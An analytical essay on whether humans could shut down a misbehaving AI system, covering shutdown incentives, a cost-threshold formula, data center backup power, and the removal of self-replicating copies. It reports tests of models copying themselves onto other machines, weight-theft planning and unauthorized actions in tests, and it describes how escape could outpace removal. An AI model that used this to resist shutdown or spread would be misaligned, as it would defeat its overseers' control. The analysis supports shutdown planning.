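The software engineer Steve Newman argued in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, on the blog Second Thoughts, that the people in charge of an off switch will put off using it. His first reason is that a shutdown harms particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, who know exactly what they are losing. The benefit is a lower chance of an uncertain disaster, spread over everyone on Earth, and few people will campaign for that.

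Doubt makes it easy to defend putting off a shutdown, because there is always another test to wait for. A successful shutdown also prevents the harm that would have shown it was necessary. Newman's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold. If NASA had postponed the launch, no explosion would have proved the engineers right, and managers might have remembered only an expensive delay.

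Newman's main example was OpenAI's board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but pressure from people around the company reversed the decision. Senior employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A reader replied under the essay that the board failed because it gave no convincing reason, and that a shutdown with a good reason would hold. The objection is fair, but it makes a shutdown's success depend on evidence that the public can understand quickly.

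In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly argued that it is hard to get companies to "turn off their revenue streams". They wrote that when tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, companies dismissed each incident because either the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too artificial to count. A company that earns money from a model has a reason to accept such explanations too easily, though they may sometimes be correct, since a test can be badly designed.

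Competition also puts pressure on companies to keep their machines running. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

### What companies have withdrawn or paused

The same filing supports the opposite argument, because Anthropic had paused. It delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved protections against theft of its weights. After three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests, the company also stopped its external cybersecurity tests. It halted some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026),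 a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI paused some training in the same year, so companies will evidently accept some delay for safety.

But these pauses affected training and testing, which bring in no money until later. Customers could go on using the existing models. Anthropic did withdraw two leading models from customers in June 2026, but under a government order. When Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, 16 hours after release, because Twitter users had taught it to write offensive posts, Tay was an experiment with no business built on it. (Microsoft accidentally put it back online a week later.)

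OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that others had grown attached to the model.

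OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. By then it had given newer models more adjustable personalities, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

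OpenAI was replacing an old product and had not announced an emergency, so it had little reason to resist the complaints in August. It might have refused to back down if it had believed the model was dangerous. Even so, the shutdown succeeded six months later, once most people had moved to something else. OpenAI also withdrew the model only from ChatGPT. Other companies' programs could still call it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

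None of these cases shows what a company would do if its main product seemed dangerous and it had no replacement.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple calculation can make the disagreement more precise. Let *C* be the cost of the shutdown, *p* the probability that the system is dangerous, *e* the probability that the shutdown works, and *L* the loss it would prevent. On average, the shutdown is worth its cost if

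*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a shutdown would cost $2 billion, less than half of Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike, and the system could cause a loss of $50 billion. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 2 / 50, or 4 percent. If it has only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold doubles to 8 percent.

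| Probability that the shutdown works | Threshold for *p* if *C* is $2 billion | Threshold for *p* if *C* is $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 10% |

The formula also separates inability from unwillingness. If officials can't stop the system, *e* is close to zero. When *e* is below 0.04, spending $2 billion on the attempt would not be justified even if the system were certain to be dangerous. If people are unwilling to stop it, *e* may be high, but they think *C* is too large or *p* too small. For a regulator who must destroy all 20 copies of a system and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, *e* is about 0.36 and the threshold for *p* is about 11 percent.

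A 4 percent threshold means accepting many false alarms. If officials shut down 25 systems that each had a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, they would be right once on average. The 25 shutdowns would cost $50 billion and prevent one loss of $50 billion, so the policy would just pay for itself. But the public would see 24 expensive mistakes and not the disaster that the other shutdown prevented, which is the difficulty Newman described.

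The people who decide on a shutdown may also face different costs and losses from society as a whole. Suppose the developer would bear the full $2 billion cost of the shutdown but only a tenth of the $50 billion loss, because a larger claim would bankrupt it. Its threshold would be 2 / 5, or 40 percent, ten times society's. Competition widens the gap. If customers can move to a rival, they lose little, so the cost to society is low, but the developer may lose those customers permanently.

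Waiting for better evidence is sometimes reasonable. If *p* is 6 percent and a shutdown today would certainly work, its expected benefit is 0.06 × $50 billion − $2 billion, or $1 billion. If a one-day investigation could settle whether the system is dangerous, officials could avoid the $2 billion cost in the 94 percent of cases where it is harmless. Waiting would then be better as long as tomorrow's shutdown had more than about a 37 percent chance of working. If *p* were 20 percent, the required chance would rise to 84 percent, making delay harder to justify. Real investigations rarely settle the question in a day, and a system that detects one may react. In a short story at the end of Newman's essay, a company's board gives its engineers 24 hours to investigate, and the AI system uses the time to move.

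All four numbers are guesses, and *L* is probably the hardest to estimate. If *L* were $5 trillion instead of $50 billion, the threshold at a cost of $2 billion would be 0.04 percent, low enough for a weak suspicion to justify a shutdown. Two officials who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether to shut the system down. The formula also treats cancelled flights and delayed operations as sums of money, and a hospital might not accept putting a price on a delayed operation.

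### How fallbacks make shutdown cheaper

The cost, *C*, is the easiest of the four numbers to change in advance. It can be reduced with fallbacks, which are other ways to do the same work when the usual system is unavailable. If fallbacks preserved three-quarters of the value lost in a $2 billion shutdown, *C* would fall to $500 million and the threshold would fall from 4 percent to 1 percent. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, and a company would have less reason to resist.

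During the October 2025 outage, AWS customers who kept synchronized copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. For an AI service, the fallback may be another developer's model. Ticong suggested testing the fallback by temporarily removing the main model from a task. Employees should then be able to finish the task without requesting new passwords, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to rely on a single model. A shutdown may therefore hurt them most.

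A backup model doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the first, as customers found on September 3. Two suppliers may share a building without their customers knowing. Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, so a business that uses Grok as a backup for Claude may depend on SpaceXAI for both. A government order covering every leading model would have the same effect as all of them failing at once.

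The most independent fallback is a person who can still do the job. The airline could keep some telephone staff and have them handle all calls for one day each month, though this would cost money even in months when nothing went wrong. Newman recommended telling users that any advanced AI may be shut down and should not run critical systems. Newman also recommended preventing too much of the economy from depending on one model.

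Software that automatically moves a hospital's scheduling assistant from a closed model to an open-weight one in an emergency would do the same for a harmful agent. A company that builds such a fallback therefore needs to be able to turn it off for one agent while leaving it on for the others.

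## Cutting the power to a data center

Even if an official finds the right building, obtains a court order, and has the electric utility disconnect the site, the computers inside may keep running. Nearly every large data center has batteries and generators in case the grid fails, and they also work when someone cuts the supply on purpose. Colgan and colleagues therefore called cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". People inside the building can do much more, because they can also switch off the generators and batteries.

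### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines. A substation lowers the voltage, and cables carry the power to the building's switchgear, cabinets of heavy switches and circuit breakers. From there it passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which usually contains batteries, and on to the racks. A power supply in each server converts it to the low-voltage direct current that chips need.

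When the grid fails, energy stored in the server's own power supply keeps the chips running, typically for 10 or 20 milliseconds, or about one cycle of the grid's alternating current. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has to take over within that time. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS electrical engineer writing in a personal capacity, described a switch that acts in a fraction of a cycle. The batteries then supply power, a signal starts the generators, and the facility continues "without dropping a transaction".

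The batteries only have to last until the generators are running, and they typically hold a few minutes' supply. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, says operators do not design the batteries to carry the load for long. Diesel engines start quickly, and Caterpillar's *On-site Power for Data Centers* mentions a maximum start-up time of 10 seconds as a specification that buyers might not always need.

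| Stage | What happens when the grid fails | How long the stage can carry the load |
|---|---|---|
| Utility feed | The supply stops or its voltage drops | Not at all |
| Switchgear | It disconnects the site from the grid and connects the generators | Not at all, since it stores no energy |
| UPS | Batteries take over within milliseconds | Usually minutes |
| Generators | They start within seconds and take over from the batteries | Up to about four days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
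| Server power supply | Stored energy covers the gap before the UPS responds | About 10 to 20 milliseconds |

Some sites use central uninterruptible power supplies that each support 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put a 3- or 4-kilowatt unit in each rack, so a large site may have thousands of them. A third design uses a spinning flywheel instead of batteries to supply power until a diesel engine starts. The generators also have to run the cooling equipment, because chips working at full power would soon overheat without it.

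### How long the fuel lasts

Diesel generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored at the site, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* says that large ones burn about 73 gallons per megawatt per hour at full load. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators, so it has an interest in making diesel look impractical, but the figure is normal for engines of this size. A site using 100 megawatts would therefore need:

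- 100 × 73 = 7,300 gallons an hour
- 7,300 × 24 = 175,200 gallons a day
- 7,300 × 96 = 700,800 gallons for four days

A site that stored only enough fuel for one or two days would need deliveries sooner. A road tanker carries very roughly 8,000 gallons, so the site would need about one tanker an hour, day and night. That could be impossible after a hurricane. Deliveries would be easier if officials had cut the power to a single site and the roads were clear, unless the officials could also stop the tankers.

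Waiting for the fuel to run out is a poor plan if the operator is determined to keep one system going, because the fuel lasts longer when the site uses less power. At half load, a four-day reserve would last about eight days. A single 2.75-megawatt generator burns about 200 gallons an hour, so if the operator shut down everything else and could use all the stored fuel for that one, 700,800 gallons would last 145 days. One such generator could power and cool more than a hundred servers, each able to hold a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

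Generator failures might stop a site sooner, but operators install spares. The California Energy Commission's *CA3 Backup Generating Facility Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2022) describes a planned four-story data center in Santa Clara with a maximum load of 96 megawatts and 44 diesel generators of 2.75 megawatts each. Forty of the generators, including eight spares, would serve the data center, and the other four offices and emergency functions. The developer, Vantage, was aiming for 99.999 percent reliability, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year.

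Pollution rules could limit the use of backup generators before the fuel runs out. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), found that data centers could reach the maximum emissions in their permits within the first few days of a prolonged outage. An operator could still run its generators past the limit and face a penalty, or ask the regulator for an exception. Long outages are rare, so few sites have had to use their full reserves. Most operators told JLARC that they had had no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting only a few hours.

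### What happened in Northern Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and several power failures there have tested their backup systems. The Chesapeake Bay Journal reported that by September 2025, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality had issued permits for 5,447 data center generators in Loudoun County alone, with a total capacity of more than 13.6 gigawatts. That is more than three times the maximum demand of the county's main cluster, which Dominion Energy, the local utility, puts at about 4.2 gigawatts. Operators may not have installed every permitted generator, but the permits allow for many spares.

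At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and tried several times to reconnect it from each end. Utilities normally do this because many faults are temporary, but this one was permanent, so each attempt caused another drop in voltage. NERC counted six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

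About 1,500 megawatts of data center load left the grid, although the utility had disconnected none of it. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* reports that the 60 sites, in Fairfax County, had all switched to backup generators. Some data centers count voltage disturbances and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, then stay on it until a person reconnects them to the grid. The third voltage drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that point and stayed off for hours. A similar disturbance on February 17, 2025, moved about 1,500 megawatts off the grid, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other eastern and midwestern states.

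In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. This was more like a deliberate cut than the line faults were, because the sites the substation served lost their supply. They used backup power for "several days" in late June and early July, the state environmental department told the Chesapeake Bay Journal. Mike Turner, a county supervisor, said the diesel generators had to run for four or five days, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. If they ran for five days, which is longer than 96 hours, some sites probably received more fuel or ran below full load.

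The largest event began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a wire pulled loose on another 230,000-volt line. Early reports put the lost load at just over 3 gigawatts, but PJM and Dominion later raised the figure to about 3.8. Dominion's preliminary timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, which accompanies Wharton (2026), records a first loss of 2,970 megawatts 24 seconds after the line failed. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused other data centers to disconnect. The timeline records this second loss, of 1,099 megawatts, about a minute after the first. In all, more than a fifth of the demand in Dominion's area left the grid, and customers reconnected it within 30 minutes.

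In the 2024 and 2026 events, the data centers responded to line faults by disconnecting from a grid that could still have supplied them and moving their computers to backup power. These events show that backup systems can take over several gigawatts in about a minute, and the substation fire shows that they can power a site for days.

A site that has switched to generators can look the same to the utility as one that has shut down, because both stop drawing power from the grid. An official who ordered a disconnection could not rely on the meter to show that the computers had stopped. People nearby might notice that the generators were running. During the 2025 outage, shoppers in a Walmart parking lot heard the generators and smelled diesel fumes, and one local campaigner compared the noise to planes landing constantly. In July 2026, a resident of Sterling measured 60 decibels at the edge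 of his property while a Vantage data center ran its generators for almost 24 hours after a power failure, Northern Virginia Magazine reported.

Authorities sometimes want data centers to leave the grid. During a heat wave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use backup generators to free up power for home air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). On July 2, the grid operator PJM had warned large customers that they might have to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. PJM did not order the switch during that heat wave, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of PJM's territory.

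### Sites that generate their own power

Some data centers run their own power plants every day, often because the utility can't connect them soon enough. In 2022, Dominion told Vantage that a $1 billion project in Virginia might have to wait up to three years for grid power, so Vantage began building a power plant at the site. According to Virginia DEQ (2026), Vantage's permit application for its data center in Sterling covered eight gas turbines, 40 emergency diesel generators, and two "black start" generators, which can restart a power plant without outside electricity.

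If such a site takes no power from the grid, an order to the electric utility won't shut it down. An order to the gas supplier might stop the turbines, but the Sterling site's 40 diesel generators could supply up to 110 megawatts. Caterpillar describes another data center with both gas and diesel generators, which partly protects it against losing either fuel supply.

Much larger plants are planned. Caterpillar is supplying 4 gigawatts of gas generators for a data center campus in Utah, more power than Austin uses, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). In West Texas, Chevron and a partner are developing a 2.67-gigawatt AI campus that must meet Microsoft's requirement of 99.999 percent reliability. Power delivery will begin in 2028, a year later than planned, because the developers allowed extra time for engineering, according to Malik's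 *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026).

Having a power plant does not guarantee a steady supply. A person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some were running only about 80 percent of the time. A site with no grid connection also can't fall back on the grid when its own equipment breaks down. But an official who needs to shut down a site can't count on such a breakdown.

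### Cutting everything from inside

The maxim about throwing a computer out of a window is much closer to true when an AI system runs in a single building whose operator cooperates. The staff know where the grid supply, generators and batteries connect, and they already isolate equipment for maintenance. They can cut all power to the building by stopping the generators, opening the circuit breakers and disconnecting the batteries. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA TODAY that stopping an AI system in one building or data center "could be trivially easy", for example by pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access.

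Electrical codes provide for a faster method called emergency power-off. In the United States, the National Electrical Code describes a control that disconnects all the electronic equipment in a computer room and the room's dedicated cooling. It also disconnects the UPS batteries from the equipment, so that firefighters are not exposed to live circuits after the main supply is off. The control is often a covered button near an exit.

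Not every data center has an emergency power-off button. The electrical code requires one for rooms that use a special set of wiring rules for computer equipment, but designers can follow the general rules instead. Many operators prefer the general rules because somebody could press the button by mistake and stop every machine in the room. Where a button exists, it may cover only one room, so stopping a whole campus could require people in several places.

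Firefighters cut all the power at the first Amazon site that drones struck in the UAE. They shut off both the building's supply and its generators, according to an AWS statement in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, so the backup equipment could not keep the site in service. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, and expected to need several more hours to restore the connection.

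The firefighters had advantages that an official trying to stop an AI system might lack. They knew which building to go to, they had authority to act there, and the owner also wanted the fire out. Even so, they shut down only that site, and the region's other zones kept running at first.

A power cut also leaves the stored files intact, so someone has to keep the power off or remove the drives before it returns. If the developer still controls the system, a software command would usually be faster and would spare the building's other users.

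### What a sudden disconnection does to the grid and the equipment

Power stations have to match demand from second to second. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, the stations are producing more electricity than the grid needs, and their generators speed up. This raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). The voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. Large enough increases can damage equipment or cause more customers and power stations to disconnect.

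The frequency reached 60.047 hertz in July 2024 and 60.092 in July 2026. These are small changes, but the 2026 change spread across the eastern half of North America within seconds, according to Ting, a company that monitors electrical faults. PJM told power stations to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. Operators and automatic devices also disconnected capacitor banks, which raise grid voltage, and no chain of blackouts followed.

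A 100-megawatt data center uses about 2.6% of the load that left the grid in July 2026, so disconnecting one such site would probably pose little danger to the wider grid. Disconnecting a whole cluster could be much more dangerous, and officials would need to work with the grid operator to do it in stages. The shock to the grid would be the same even if every site switched to generators and all the computers kept running. NERC also warned that large loads can cause problems if they reconnect too quickly, so officials would need a plan for restoring power after a false alarm.

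Regulators now want data centers to stay connected during brief grid disturbances. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year. PJM expects rules on how much disturbance a site must tolerate to follow in 2027, and Texas has had its own such rules since August. These rules could prevent many unnecessary switches to backup power, but a site could still use its generators when it loses grid power.

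Inside the building, a sudden cut ends every running process and can damage files that programs are writing. It may also strain the electrical equipment. Malik reported that rapid swings in the power used by AI data centers had worn out batteries within months or even weeks and broken parts of gas engines. One person said turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Cracked or worn equipment can cause an electric arc, which may damage the AI chips.

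That damage came from repeated swings during normal use, so it is only weak evidence of what one shutdown would do. The risk is probably greatest at a site with its own power plant and no grid connection, because its generators would lose their entire load at once. Staff can reduce the strain by stopping the computers in stages before they cut the power. But this takes longer, and an AI system trying to avoid a shutdown might notice the first machines stopping.

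## Removing copies faster than they spread, and telling when none is left

When staff cut every source of power to a data center, the processes inside it end. If the same system also runs in 19 other buildings, officials still have to shut it down there, and it may spread to more places in the meantime. An agent with access to other computers might copy itself to them, and people who want to keep a model can copy its weights at any time. Whether officials ever remove every copy depends on how fast they remove them and how fast new ones appear.

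### Growth against removal

Biologists use a simple equation for bacteria under attack from an antibiotic, and it also suits this problem. Let *N* be the number of running copies, *g* the rate at which copies give rise to new ones, and *d* the rate at which officials remove them. Then

change in *N* per day = (*g* − *d*) × *N*

and after *t* days, a starting number *N*₀ becomes *N*₀ × e^((*g* − *d*)*t*). The copies multiply if *g* is larger than *d* and die out if *d* is larger than *g*.

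Suppose the copies double every five days without removal, so *g* is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 per day. If a team removes 10 percent of them each day, *d* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The logarithm converts the daily percentage into a continuous rate. Because *g* is still larger than *d*, the copies keep spreading, doubling about every three weeks. If the team removes 20 percent a day, *d* rises to 0.223 and the copies die out.

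| Share of copies removed each day | What happens to 1,000 copies that would otherwise double every five days |
|---|---|
| None | They double every 5 days |
| 10% | They double about every 3 weeks |
| 13% | Their number stays about the same |
| 20% | The number falls below one in about 82 days |
| 30% | The number falls below one in about 32 days |
| 50% | The number falls below one in about 12 days |

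To break even, the team has to remove half the copies in the time they would take to double. Just above that rate, a little more effort saves a lot of time: removing 30 percent of the copies a day instead of 20 percent cuts the work from twelve weeks to less than five. Below the break-even rate, the team can be losing without knowing it. At 10 percent a day, it would remove 100 copies on the first day and about 200 a day three weeks later, so it would report steady improvement even though the number of copies had doubled.

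Every five days of delay in starting also doubles the initial number of copies and, if 20 percent are removed each day, adds about eight days to the removal. Organizations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure from the security company Mandiant cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). A ten-day delay would mean four times as many copies and 16 more days of work.

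The copies can't multiply forever, because they run out of suitable machines. If there are *K* such machines, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the share already occupied, the rate becomes *g* × (1 − *N*/*K*). The number of copies then settles at *K* × (1 − *d*/*g*). For the team that removes 10 percent a day, that is about 24 percent of all the suitable machines, and it stays there for as long as the team keeps working. The team can bring the number down further by reducing *K*. If it repairs the security flaw on each machine it cleans, the system can't use that flaw to take the machine again.

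### Two worms, a botnet and a mining ban

On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though this was little more than a guess. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it ran anyway, so copies piled up until the machines could do little besides run them.

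The Morris worm deleted its own files and ran from working memory, so restarting a computer removed it, as the "throw it out a window" maxim implies. But a restarted computer was soon reinfected if it was still connected and unrepaired. Programmers at Berkeley, Purdue and elsewhere developed fixes within about a day, and most sites had recovered within several days. *N* fell quickly because the administrators of a small network both lowered *K* and raised *d*.

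Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. A month earlier, Microsoft had published a fix for the Windows flaw it used, but millions of owners had not installed it. Conficker saved itself to disk, so it survived restarts. In early 2009, a coalition of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses where infected machines looked for instructions, and the worm's makers later abandoned it. Counts of infected IP addresses had peaked at roughly six million. Six years after the takeover, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines still carried the worm.

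That is a net removal rate of about 0.1 percent a day. At that rate, going from a million copies to none would take nearly 40 more years, although the computers would wear out sooner. The Delft researchers also found that countries with national centers to help owners clean their machines had done no visibly better than others. Conficker did little that an owner would notice, so few owners had a reason to act.

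Emotet was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one group. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized several hundred of its servers. The infected computers took instructions from those servers, so the police could use them to send out a version of the program that uninstalled itself that April. For this kind of system, *d* could be very large because every copy contacted the same servers.

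Emotet came back in mid-November, when computers infected with another criminal program, TrickBot, began to download it and the botnet grew again. Someone who had the code, or could rebuild it, was evidently still free. An AI system whose weights are on a drive in a drawer could return in the same way, even if officials had removed every running copy.

These programs differ from a leading AI model mainly in the hardware they need. None was much larger than a megabyte, and all ran on ordinary computers. China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a better guide to what happens when the hardware is scarce. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialized machines that use a great deal of electricity to perform calculations in return for payment in bitcoin. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46 percent of the world's mining capacity in April 2021. The government ordered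 a crackdown in May, and by July China's measured share was zero.

Worldwide mining capacity fell by about half and then recovered by the end of the year, and Bitcoin never stopped running. Miners shipped machines abroad, and companies elsewhere expanded. The American share rose from about 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August. By September, China's share was back above 20 percent, apparently because miners there were operating in secret. These shares are uncertain because miners can disguise their location.

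The ban suggests that needing scarce, bulky hardware lengthens an escape from minutes to months. Moving AI servers may be even harder than moving mining machines, because a mining machine weighs about as much as a suitcase and works almost anywhere with cheap power, while a server for a large model is much heavier and needs more careful cooling. But nobody has to ship a server abroad if a suitable one is already available to rent there. The miners also had a strong reason to continue, because those who remained earned more per machine after the others left. Similarly, if a shutdown left customers without an AI model they wanted, the hosts that still had it could charge more.

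### What tests of self-copying have found

People copied the mining operations and rebuilt Emotet, but researchers have also tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), from Fudan University in Shanghai, found that 11 of 32 AI systems could set up a working copy of themselves. Some of them had only 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the systems access to the destination in advance, so the test did not include breaking in.

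The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks the problem into separate tasks, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence yet of models trying spontaneously, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* noted.

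In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence, including the break-in. They instructed agents to copy a model to another computer, which they had deliberately made vulnerable. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead.

| Model doing the copying | Release | Attempts that produced a working copy |
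|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% |

These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 drops to 73 percent and GPT-5.4 to 15 percent. But refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

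In another trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and copied itself to three more, with each copy making the next. The four machines were on three continents. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

A low success rate does not by itself prevent growth. In Air and colleagues' tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of attempts at a first copy but only 6 percent of attempts at a third. At 6 percent, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce another. If each attempt took an hour and there was always another vulnerable machine to try, it would still produce a new copy in less than a day. In practice, a shortage of vulnerable machines would probably limit growth long before the number of attempts did.

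Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) released an AI-driven worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. In seven days it reached 20.4 machines on average, and the longest chain was seven generations of copies. Going from one machine to about 20 in a week means doubling roughly every 1.6 days. The experiment had no defenders, but they would have had to clean about 35 percent of the infected machines every day to keep the number of infected machines from growing. The researchers had also left out the worm's ability to hide.

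Most of the machines in that network could not run the model. They sent their questions to captured machines that had a suitable accelerator, so there were more infected machines than copies of the model. Removing a machine with an accelerator would slow such a worm more than removing one without, though Guan and colleagues stressed that removing any single machine would not stop it.

Anthropic published the most disputed of these results in October 2026. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model slowly on 15 cheap television boxes joined together, none of which could have held it alone. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, an agent using the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 got a working AI model onto all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could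 do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic projected that they would be able to complete it by the end of 2026, and expected the number of infected devices to then double every few days.

That projection includes the five-day doubling time used above. At that rate, growing from one device to two million would take about 105 days. Anthropic based its estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of television boxes, which peaked at two million devices. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers called the estimate rough because it relied on one kind of device and one past botnet.

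Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the simulated devices had no passwords and that the agents had been told to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the company's post. The criticism of the test conditions is fair and also applies to Palisade's machines, but it bears more on how soon such spread might happen than on whether it can. In the Palisade tests, the success rate of Anthropic's models on the same easy target rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, so an official planning for the next few years should not assume that *g* is zero.

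### What would limit the spread

The need for accelerators keeps *K* small for large models. One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up a server with eight of the newest chips. Air and colleagues acknowledged that few internet-accessible servers have suitable accelerators, and thought that finding poorly secured ones would probably be the main obstacle to spread outside a laboratory. Owners of such expensive machines also have more reason to watch for unauthorized programs than owners of old Windows computers had to watch for Conficker.

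An agent could rent servers instead of breaking into them, but somebody would have to pay. One server cost about $1,300 a day in November 2026, so running 1,000 copies of a model like K3.1 Pro, each on its own server, would cost $1.3 million a day. When the money ran out, the hosts would close the accounts for nonpayment, without needing a court order or knowing that they were removing an AI system. For agents that are still under control, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that the organizations deploying them set advance limits on total spending and the number of agents. Both limits would hold down *g*. An agent that stole computing or money would not have to cover the bill itself, but each theft would create a victim who may report it.

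Copying a large model is also hard to hide. The bigger Qwen model in the Palisade tests was about 119 gigabytes, well over 100,000 times the size of a typical worm. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, one transfer would take 13 hours. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specializes in testing computer defenses, compared sending that much data after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. A system could spread more slowly to be less noticeable, but that would lower *g* and give officials more time. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reported that Anthropic's researchers also saw this trade-off as an advantage for defenders.

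The traffic stands out less in companies that work with AI, where people move files of this size every day. Air and colleagues found that their agents transferred the weights in several ways, and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. An immediate alarm is therefore of limited use if nobody looks at it until the next morning.

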